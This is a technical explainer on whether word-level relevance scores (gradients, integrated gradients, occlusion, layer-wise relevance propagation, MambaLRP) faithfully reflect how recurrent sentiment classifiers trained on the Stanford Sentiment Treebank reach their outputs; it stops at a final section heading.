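# Are word-level relevance scores faithful to recurrent sentiment models?

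## Recurrent sentiment models, relevance scores and the meaning of faithfulness

Sentiment analysis is the task of working out from a text whether its writer approves or disapproves of something. A recurrent sentiment classifier is a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time, updates an internal summary after each word, and outputs a class such as "positive" or "very negative" at the end. The network gives no reasons for its output, so explanation methods assign each word a relevance score, a number that is meant to show how far the word pushed the network towards or away from the class.

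A high relevance score on "awful" in a negative review looks right whether or not the network relied on that word. Checking whether it did is hard because nobody has an independent record of what the network relied on. Most experiments on this question date from 2015 to 2020 and concern networks that are tiny by present standards, but the question is still open for much larger ones.

### How the classifier works

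A network computes with numbers, so it first converts each word into a word embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents that word wherever it occurs. Training can adjust these numbers along with the network's other parameters.

A recurrent network carries a second list of numbers, the hidden state, from word to word. At step $t$, it combines the embedding of the current word, $x_t$, with the previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$, to produce the new hidden state, $h_t$. After the last step, $T$, the vector $h_T$ has to represent the whole sentence.

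The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell $c_t$ and three gates. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other signal and so sets how much of it passes. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give equations equivalent to these:

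$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= \tanh(U_g x_t + W_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
i_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are weights and biases learned in training. The function sigm maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content that the current word could add to memory. The input gate $i_t$ scales this candidate, the forget gate $f_t$ scales what the cell already held, and the output gate $o_t$ scales the cell's contribution to the hidden state. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero.

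In a made-up example, a single unit's cell holds 0.8 after a few pleasant words, and the next word produces a candidate of −0.6, an input gate of 0.9 and a forget gate of 0.5. The new cell value is 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.14. The new word contributed the −0.54 that took the total below zero, but it also helped to set the forget gate that halved the 0.8, so it is unclear how much of the change belongs to it. When two signals multiply, no obvious rule divides the credit between them, and explanation methods differ sharply in how they do it.

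A linear layer turns the last hidden state into one prediction score per class, $f_c(\mathbf{x}) = w_c^\top h_T + b_c$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole sequence of embeddings. The model predicts the class with the highest score. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM over the words in their normal order and another over the words in reverse, then concatenates their final hidden states before the linear layer. The first LSTM therefore reads the last words of the sentence just before producing its final hidden state, while the second reads them first.

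### The data and the model behind most of the experiments

The standard dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced. It contains 11,855 sentences from movie reviews on Rotten Tomatoes: 8,544 for training, 1,101 for validation and 2,210 for testing. Unusually, it labels parts of sentences as well as whole ones. A parser split the sentences into 215,154 grammatical phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. Raters mostly used only a few of the positions, so the researchers merged the ratings into five classes, from very negative to very positive. A two-class version drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, and leaves 1,821 for testing.

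The phrase labels are useful for studying how words combine. In "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", the phrase "intelligent humor" is positive although the sentence is negative. A classifier that only adds up the sentiment of individual words will tend to get this sentence wrong, and an explanation that treats each word separately may not adequately describe a classifier that gets it right.

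Most of what follows concerns a bidirectional LSTM that Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained on the treebank's phrases and sentences for *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* and then released. It has 60-dimensional word embeddings and a hidden layer of 60 units. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 48.8% on five classes and 87.8% on two. Arras and colleagues got 46.3% and 82.9% when they ran the released model on the test sentences. These lower figures are the relevant ones because the explanation experiments used that copy. Random guessing among five classes would give 20%, so the model has learned a good deal, but it still misclassifies more than half of the test sentences on the five-class task.

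Classifiers have improved a lot since then. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) lists 55.5% and 93.1% for a 2019 classifier based on BERT, a transformer network, which processes the words of a sentence together instead of in sequence. In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached 61.95% on the same five-class test set with a fine-tuned language model of 4 billion parameters. Models that carry a hidden state along the sequence are still used, now mainly state space models such as Mamba. A bidirectional version of Mamba is the baseline in *Hybrid CNN-Mamba Enhancement Network for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025).

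### Relevance scores and target classes

A relevance score always belongs to one word in one sentence, and it always concerns one class. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, define it as a measure of the word's importance for or against the model's prediction towards a chosen target class $c$. Most methods first assign a score to every dimension $d$ of the word's embedding and then add these up:

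$$R_{x_t} = \sum_{d} R_{x_{t,d}}$$

A word's total is positive if the word counted for the target class and negative if it counted against it. Arras and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, to score the words in the test sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", with "very positive" as the target class. They found a positive score for "worthy" and a negative one for "difficult". A human reader can see that "difficult" describes the genre and is no criticism of the film, but the score reflects how the network used the word, which was apparently as evidence against "very positive".

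A word's relevance score depends on which class is being explained. The classifier has five outputs, each with its own weights in the last layer, so a sentence has five sets of scores, and those for "very negative" need not mirror those for "very positive". Researchers usually explain either the true class, which human raters assigned, or the class the model predicted. These are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, scores for the predicted class indicate what led to the incorrect answer, while scores for the true class indicate what kept the model from the correct one. Arras and colleagues (2019) used the true class when they deleted words, but they recommend the predicted class for understanding a single prediction because they found those explanations more helpful in practice.

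### Faithfulness and plausibility

The classifier gets the sentence "it never fails to engage us" wrong. Human raters labeled it "very positive", and the word "fails" receives a strongly negative relevance score for that target class. A user looking for the model's faults would probably conclude that "fails" outweighed "never", and would look for other reviews in which a negated negative word has the same effect.

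That is a good plan if the score reflects what happened inside the network. But a method that marks emotionally loaded words regardless of what the network does with them could produce the same heat map (the sentence with each word coloured by its score). The user might then spend weeks repairing a fault that the model does not have while the real one remains.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual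 reasoning.

Plausibility can mislead someone who is looking for a model's errors. Arras and colleagues point out that a heat map may look odd either because the explanation method is poor or because the classifier has made a mistake. A faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look odd, so a user who chooses methods by how sensible their output seems will tend to discard the explanations that would have exposed a fault.

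Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They also argue that researchers should not score explanations against human answers, because those answers carry assumptions about what the model should do, and an explanation has to cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. They are equally suspicious of model parts that look like built-in explanations, such as attention weights.

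Even if relevance scores help users perform better, that is little evidence that the scores are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that the tests of faithfulness in the literature rest on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse.

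One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. But the assumption is easy to doubt, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return identical results.

Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a small change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. This is hard to test on text because words are discrete and swapping even one can change the meaning of a sentence. Under this assumption, a single counterexample can show that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful would require testing a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

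The remaining assumption, which matters most for word-level scores, is that some parts of the input are more important than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps depend on it, and so does the practice of deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes. The assumption seems doubtful for sentiment because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it, and because an LSTM multiplies signals together at every step. A single score per word cannot represent an effect that two words have only jointly.

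No method is likely to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation. For a ten-word sentence, it replaces everything two LSTMs computed over ten steps with ten numbers, which are bound to misrepresent the computation on some inputs. Critics can therefore keep finding counter-examples to every method, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary by model and task. In their example, a method could fail on question answering and still serve for the sentiment of movie reviews. It might also vary by region of the input space, so that one could trust the scores on some sentences but not on others.

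This seems the right way to put the question, but it requires a scale for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg left as a challenge to the field. Nobody has resolved it in the six years since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses the same two definitions and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can change with the task and the model.

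Researchers mainly use three kinds of indirect measures of faithfulness for recurrent sentiment models. In a known-answer test, they train a network on a task where they know which inputs it must use, such as adding two numbers within a longer sequence, and check whether those inputs receive the relevance. In a deletion test, they remove words from real sentences in order of relevance and measure how the prediction changes. They also check whether negators such as "not" and intensifiers such as "very" get scores that fit their effect on neighbouring words. This last check relies on human expectations, so it concerns plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

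## Computing relevance scores from gradients, word removal and backward propagation

Each method scores the words of a single sentence using a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Some methods measure how steeply the class score changes around that sentence. Others remove a word and record the change in the score, or trace the score back through the network to the words. Most of these methods would agree on a classifier that only added up word contributions, but on an LSTM they often disagree, sometimes even about whether a word counted for or against the class.

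### Squared gradients and Gradient × Input

The gradient of the class score $f_c$ with respect to a word's embedding contains one number per embedding dimension: the rate at which the score would change if that dimension increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes it for every word in one forward and one backward pass. Li and colleagues plotted the absolute values of these numbers. To get one score per word, Arras and colleagues squared them and added them up:

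$$R_{x_t} = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c(\mathbf{x}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Over a whole sentence, these scores add up to the squared length of the full gradient, which has no fixed relation to the class score.

Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot identify a word as evidence against the class. Restoring the signs would not be enough to fix this, because a gradient describes what would happen if the word changed, not what the word contributes. With "very negative" as the target class, Arras and colleagues found that squared gradients sometimes gave fairly high scores to "thrilling", "master" and "must-see". When they ranked all the words in the test set for the class "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and the bottom ten were mostly words like "into", "that" and "a". Under this method, a low score marks a word that hardly matters,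 and words that oppose the class can rank near the top alongside words that support it.

A linear approximation justifies using gradients. Near the given sentence, $f_c(\mathbf{x}) \approx w^\top \mathbf{x} + b$, where $w$ is the gradient. Li and colleagues found a sentence for which this justification fails. A simple recurrent network without gates classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its gradients were large only for "the plot is interesting". Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network predicted positive sentiment with high confidence. The negative classification must therefore have depended on "I hate the movie", which the gradients did not show.

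Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

$$R_{x_t} = \left(\nabla_{x_t} f_c(\mathbf{x})\right)^\top x_t$$

Gradient × Input takes no more computation, and its scores can be negative. If the class score were $w^\top \mathbf{x}$ with no constant, the word scores would add up to it exactly. In an LSTM they add up to $(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f_c)^\top \mathbf{x}$, which can be far from the class score because tanh and the sigmoid flatten out for large inputs. Suppose the whole model were tanh applied to a single input of 3. The output is 0.995, but the slope there is only about 0.0099, so Gradient × Input gives a score of about 0.03 to an input that produced the entire output.

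### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the actual input $\mathbf{x}$. The score of input dimension $i$ is

$$R_{x_i} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

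For text, they suggest a baseline of zero embeddings, so that $\alpha$ scales every word embedding in the sentence from zero to its full value. The scores add up to $f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. In the tanh example, the path crosses the steep part of the curve near zero, so the input gets the full score of 0.995.

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Recent comparisons use between 16 and 30 points. A possible weakness for text is that an embedding at 40% strength does not correspond to any word, so the scores depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs that never appeared in training.

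Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. This suits faithful explanations only if such networks also reach their outputs in the same way, and the earlier example of the two sorting programs suggests that they need not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the claim that the axioms single out integrated gradients, and gives new sets of axioms that do.

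### Occlusion

Occlusion sets a word's embedding to zero, runs the network again and compares the outputs. Arras and colleagues distinguish a version based on class scores from one based on probabilities:

$$R_{x_t} = f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}_{|x_t=0}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_{x_t} = P_c(\mathbf{x}) - P_c(\mathbf{x}_{|x_t=0}), \qquad P_c = \frac{\exp f_c}{\sum_k \exp f_k}$$

The score difference and the probability difference can have opposite signs. Suppose a two-class model gives the target class a score of 2 and the other class a score of 1, and removing a word lowers these scores to 1.5 and −1. The target's score difference is +0.5, so by this measure the word supported the target. But removing the word raises the target's probability from 0.73 to 0.92, a difference of −0.19, because the word increased the other class's score much more. The probability difference seems more relevant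 to why the model chose one class over the others.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a third quantity. They took $S = -\log P$ for the correct class and measured its relative change when they erased a word $w$:

$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\text{without } w} - S}{S}$$

Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would cap the importance of any word at 1. Their reported values reach 104, for "masterpiece", so they must have computed it this way round. Dividing by $S$ magnifies the importance of words in sentences that the model classified confidently. If erasing a word lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, its importance is 5.6. An equal drop from 0.5 to 0.1 gives an importance of 2.3.

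The target here is always the correct class, so a negative value marks a word that misled the model. Erasing "skip" from the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" cut $S$ by 83%, and erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" cut it by 82%. Li and colleagues used such lists to find constructions their bidirectional LSTM handled badly, including irony and the use of sentiment words to describe a film's plot.

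The table below gives the number of steps each method takes for a sentence of $T$ words, counting one step per word per pass, and what its scores add up to. The last two columns show the scores on two made-up functions of two inputs, both of which output 1 to three decimal places. The first is $\tanh(a+b)$ with $a=b=3$, where either input alone produces almost the full output. The second is $a \times b$ with $a=b=1$, where neither input has any effect without the other.

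| Method | Steps | Total of the scores | Either input is enough | Both inputs are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | $2T$ | $\lVert\nabla f_c\rVert^2$ | 0.000 each | 1 each |
| Gradient × Input | $2T$ | $(\nabla f_c)^\top\mathbf{x}$ | 0.000 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients | $2mT$ | $f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}')$ | 0.500 each | 0.5 each |
| Occlusion | about $T^2$ | no fixed total | 0.005 each | 1 each |

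A review that contains both "gorgeous" and "charming" may resemble the first function. Removing one word changes little because the other suffices, so occlusion assigns almost no relevance to either. When two words count only in combination, occlusion assigns each of them the full effect, and the total is twice the output. Integrated gradients splits the output evenly in both cases and gets the total right, but the even split is a convention and does not show whether one word would have sufficed or both were needed.

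Occlusion is slow on long documents, but for a 20-word sentence it takes about 400 steps, fewer than the 1,200 that integrated gradients needs with 30 points.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation through linear layers and activations

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the network's internal values as well as its output. It first runs the network forward, then sets the relevance of the target class's output to $f_c(\mathbf{x})$ and that of the other outputs to zero. It then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. If no relevance is gained or lost along the way, the word scores add up to $f_c(\mathbf{x})$, a property called conservation. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, or $2T$ steps in total.

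In a linear layer, unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed to that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit whose value and relevance are both 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the unit's value therefore receives relevance of the opposite sign to the unit's relevance.

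The small constant $\epsilon$, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the denominator away from zero when the contributions nearly cancel, but it absorbs a little relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies LRP to language models that also take images, warns about unstable denominators in deep networks.

The bias $b_j$ also receives a share of the relevance, which is lost from the total because the bias belongs to no word. In their 2017 experiments, Arras and colleagues also tried spreading this share evenly over the layer's inputs, which makes conservation exact. That version did slightly worse when they deleted words in order of relevance, so they kept the version that loses the bias's share.

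Activation functions such as tanh have one input and one output, and LRP passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. In the tanh example, the input of 3 receives the full 0.995. This is one way LRP differs from Gradient × Input. The two methods give the same scores if $\epsilon = 0$ and the network's only nonlinearities are max pooling and the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Arras and colleagues point out that the methods are not equivalent for an LSTM, because of its activations and products, although some papers had treated them as equivalent in general.

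### Why the gate gets nothing

The remaining operation is the product of a gate and a signal, $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, which occurs three times in every LSTM step. The rule that Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 is

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

When a gate multiplies a signal, all of the product's relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. The reasoning was that the gate already determines in the forward pass how much of the signal survives. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the next sum and the epsilon rule sends little relevance back to it. The gate's value therefore affects how much relevance reaches the product, but not how that relevance is divided between the gate and the signal.

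This is an intuition about what gates are for, and other divisions are possible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and says researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, offer a justification based on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point using its slopes there.

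Let $a_g$ and $a_s$ be the inputs to the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The argument models the relevance of the product as

$$\hat{R}(a_g, a_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(a_g)\cdot\tanh(a_s)\cdot k$$

where $k$ is a constant chosen to match the relevance that actually arrived. The next step is to expand this function around a nearby point where it is zero, since the aim is to account for all of the relevance. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the function is zero only where $a_s = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(a_g, 0)$. The first-order terms of the expansion are

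$$
\begin{aligned}
R_g &= \mathrm{sigm}'(a_g)\cdot\tanh(0)\cdot k\cdot(a_g - a_g) = 0\\
R_s &= \mathrm{sigm}(a_g)\cdot\tanh'(0)\cdot k\cdot(a_s - 0) = \mathrm{sigm}(a_g)\cdot a_s\cdot k
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term vanishes, as the rule requires, but the signal's term contains $a_s$ where the quantity to explain contains $\tanh(a_s)$. The two are almost equal for small signals, but at $a_s = 3$ tanh has saturated and the first-order term is about three times too large. The decomposition would be exact if the network used the identity or a ReLU in place of tanh. Saturation is still no reason to assign relevance to the gate, because the expansion moves only along $a_s$ and the higher-order corrections therefore also belong to the signal.

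The more serious objection is that expanding around $(a_g, 0)$ holds the gate at its actual value and removes only the signal, although the words also determine the gate's value. If a network handled "not" by closing the forget gate on an earlier positive signal, this rule would assign "not" no relevance for doing so. "Not" could receive relevance only through the new content it added to memory.

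### One cell update under four rules

Suppose an LSTM unit has 0.4 in its memory cell and the same values as in the earlier example for its forget gate (0.5), input gate (0.9) and candidate (−0.6). The carried memory contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the new input contributes 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.54, so the new cell value is −0.34.

Suppose the class score equals this cell value, so the relevance to divide is also −0.34. If we ignore the stabiliser, the epsilon rule gives 0.20 to the carried memory and −0.54 to the new input. Each of these terms is the product of a gate and a signal, so its relevance must be divided again between the two. If all of it goes to the signal, the old cell content gets 0.20 and the candidate gets −0.54.

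Arras and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The proportional rule, which Ding and colleagues had proposed in 2017, divides relevance according to the values of gate and signal. The absolute rule does the same but ignores signs, and the half rule gives equal parts to both. Applied to the −0.54, they give:

| Rule | Gate's share of the relevance | Gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
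| Signal takes all | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Proportional | $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$ | −1.62 | +1.08 |
| Absolute | $\lvert z_g\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | −0.324 | −0.216 |
| Half | 1/2 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The proportional rule conserves the total, since −1.62 + 1.08 = −0.54, but the individual shares make little sense. The candidate is the only negative number in the product, yet it is counted as positive evidence. This happens because the denominator adds two numbers that the network multiplied, here 0.9 + (−0.6) = 0.3. If the candidate had been −0.89, the denominator would have been 0.01, and the shares would have been about −72 and +71 for a product of −0.80.

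A stabiliser can limit this, but only by absorbing relevance. For the sentiment model, Arras and colleagues had to raise $\epsilon$ to 0.2 with the proportional rule, while 0.001 was enough with the other rules. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gate and the candidate in the example would receive −0.97 and +0.65. These add up to −0.32, so 40% of the relevance would be lost.

The absolute and half rules have no such problem at the product, but neither did much better than random ordering when Arras and colleagues deleted words, and both did poorly on arithmetic tasks. The rule that assigns no relevance to the gate did well on both word deletion and arithmetic. Researchers are still proposing new definitions of relevance for LSTM cells. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), for example, normalises the relevance shares at each of the cell's three layers.

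### Forget gates and the scores of early words

The memory cell passes through a forget gate at every step, so the content that a word added early in the sentence has gone through many of them by the end. Arras and colleagues worked out what this does to the scores in a simplified LSTM whose candidates depend only on the current word. If the signal takes everything, the relevance of the content added $k$ steps before the end is

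$$R_{T-k} = \left(\prod_{s=T-k+1}^{T} f_s\right) i_{T-k}\, g_{T-k}\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the relevance per unit of the final cell value and is the same for all words. The product in brackets usually shrinks quickly. After ten forget gates of 0.9, about 35% of the original contribution is left, and after ten gates of 0.5 only about 0.1% is.

This shrinkage is appropriate because the forward pass shrank the word's contribution by the same factor. If little of that contribution remains, a faithful score for the word should be small. A bidirectional LSTM also reduces the effect, because its second LSTM reads the first words last.

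Arras and colleagues divided each of the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words into ten parts and added up the sentiment model's absolute relevance scores in each part. For every target class except "neutral", most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentence. They suggest that longer reviews tend to open by describing the film and end with a judgement. That would explain the pattern, but forgetting in the left-to-right LSTM would also shift relevance towards the end, and the two causes can't be distinguished from these totals.

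Another option is to change the network. Arras and colleagues describe an LSTM that is easier to explain. Its forget gate is fixed at 1, its candidates are always positive, and its gates receive no direct input from the current word. As a result, stored values do not decay, contributions to the cell cannot cancel, and each word enters memory only through its candidate, so assigning no relevance to the gates takes none away from the current word. They demonstrated these changes on reinforcement learning, but the changes are of little help in understanding an existing sentiment classifier.

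### MambaLRP

Mamba, a state space model, has a recurrent part that resembles the LSTM's memory cell:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The matrix $\bar{A}_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, so it acts as a forget gate. The network computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the input at each step.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to this architecture by starting from Gradient × Input and checking, layer by layer, whether the total relevance going into a layer equals the total coming out. The totals differ in three places. The repairs all use the "detach" operation from the deep-learning library PyTorch, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. Below, $[\,\cdot\,]_{\text{cst}}$ marks a detached value.

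The SiLU activation function, $y = x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, is the simplest case. The input $x$ appears twice, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$$

Conservation requires only the term with $y$. At $x = 2$ and a slope $\partial f/\partial y$ of 1, the output is 1.76, but the input would receive a relevance of 2.18. Writing the function as $y = x\cdot[\sigma(x)]_{\text{cst}}$, which treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, removes the surplus.

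In the recurrent part, the surplus comes from $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$. Because these matrices depend on the input, the gradient reaches the input through them as well as through $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. Detaching all three fixes this, because backpropagation then treats them as constants. This amounts to the LSTM rule that assigns no relevance to the gates. The matrices likewise receive none, and the state and the input share the relevance in proportion to their contributions.

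Each Mamba block also multiplies the output of its recurrent part, $z_A$, by a gate $z_B = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x))$. Once the other two repairs are in place, both factors are locally linear in the block's input, so Gradient × Input counts their product twice, as it did for $a \times b$ in the table of made-up functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues detach half of the product:

$$y = 0.5\,(z_A z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{cst}}$$

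Each factor then receives half the relevance. Applying ordinary Gradient × Input to the modified network yields the MambaLRP scores. The modifications do not change the class scores. Biases still absorb some of the relevance.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with Mamba models they had fine-tuned to accuracies between 92% and 94%. They masked each sentence's words from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output for the predicted class. A larger area means the ranking better separated words that mattered to the output from words that did not, and a random ranking scores about zero. The table includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and MambaAttr, which rewrites the recurrence as attention weights.

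| Method | Mamba, 130 million parameters | Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.078 | −0.043 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.377 | −0.675 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.857 | 0.322 |
| MambaAttr | 1.190 | 0.341 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 1.157 |

Since the measure is in units of the model's output, methods can be compared within a column but not across columns. Gradient × Input was close to random on both models, and SmoothGrad ranked second on one but did worse than random on the other. On the larger model, the score closest to MambaLRP's was 0.820, from a basic form of LRP with a special rule only for normalisation layers. On a set of short biographies, MambaLRP took 0.031 seconds per explanation, about the same as Gradient × Input at 0.034, while Integrated Gradients took 0.97.

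Most of the gain comes from the repair to the recurrence, which carries over the LSTM rule. On the smaller model, leaving out this repair lowered the result from 1.978 to 0.577. Leaving out the repair for the gate lowered it to 1.721, and leaving out the one for SiLU lowered it to 1.943.

### Why an equal split works in Mamba

At the block's gate, MambaLRP splits relevance equally, as does the half rule, which did badly in LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried the analogue of the successful LSTM rule, detaching $z_B$ so that the recurrent part received all the relevance. The result on SST-2 dropped to 1.577, below the 1.721 they got with no repair at the gate, even though detaching $z_B$ conserves relevance there and leaving the gate unrepaired does not. Conserving relevance evidently does not guarantee a better ranking. They attribute the equal split's better result to its staying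 closer to the direction of the gradient.

The gates also sit in different places. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every word, so the half rule would divert half of the remaining relevance at every step back through the sentence. After ten steps, less than a thousandth would remain on the direct path through the memory cell. Mamba's block gate lies outside the recurrence and acts once per block. MambaLRP assigns no relevance to the controlling quantities inside the recurrence, where repeated halving would cause the same loss.

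The kind of gate probably matters too. A sigmoid gate with an input near zero is half open, so it can receive a sizeable share of relevance. The epsilon rule then divides that share by the near-zero input. If the input is 0.01, the sum of contributions of 1.00 and −0.99, each contribution gets roughly ninety times the gate's relevance, with opposite signs. A SiLU gate with an input near zero also has a value near zero, so its relevance shrinks along with the denominator and the ratio stays moderate.

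A newer method suggests a way to see both rules as instances of one. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, explain the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image. When two factors $a$ and $b$ move from reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, their rule is

$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

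If both reference values are zero, this is an equal split. If the gate's reference is its current value and the signal's reference is zero, the signal gets all the relevance. A SiLU gate is zero when its input is zero, but a sigmoid gate is 0.5, so an equal split assumes a reference that an LSTM gate cannot reach. With a reference of 0.5 for the input gate in the worked example and 0 for the candidate, the gate would get −0.12 and the candidate −0.42. This is roughly halfway between giving the signal everything and an equal split, and the gate gets some relevance for having opened.

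### Recent methods for images and video

Even when all the candidate rules conserve relevance, the choice among them affects the scores. Kakati and Puhan replaced their symmetric treatment of a three-way product in an image model with versions that assign joint effects according to the order in which the factors change. Total relevance stayed exactly the same, but the new maps had rank correlations of only 0.83 to 0.85 with the originals. Changing how relevance is propagated back through the recurrent state also preserved the total, but lowered the correlation to 0.54 in one case. When they replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on two image models, by 4.16 to 3.88 and 3.81 to 3.72. With blurred pixels, they could not establish an advantage on either model.

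*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) computes relevance for video without a backward pass. It unrolls the recurrence to write the final state as a sum with one term per image patch. Each term is shrunk by a product of decay factors, much like the product of forget gates. This is exact within a block but approximate across blocks. On a small video model, the method identified the important frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets, but MambaLRP located the important regions better on all three.

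MambaLRP also gave the first frame the highest relevance in 67% of 300 clips, compared with 28% for READ and about 6% expected by chance. In this model's reversed scan, the first frame is processed just before the state is passed to the classifier, so its contribution has faded least. READ is designed to reduce this preference for the first frame by dividing each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much could have reached the classifier from that position. If the model does rely more on the first frame, this correction removes some relevance that was accurate.

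## Scoring phrases and their interactions with contextual decomposition

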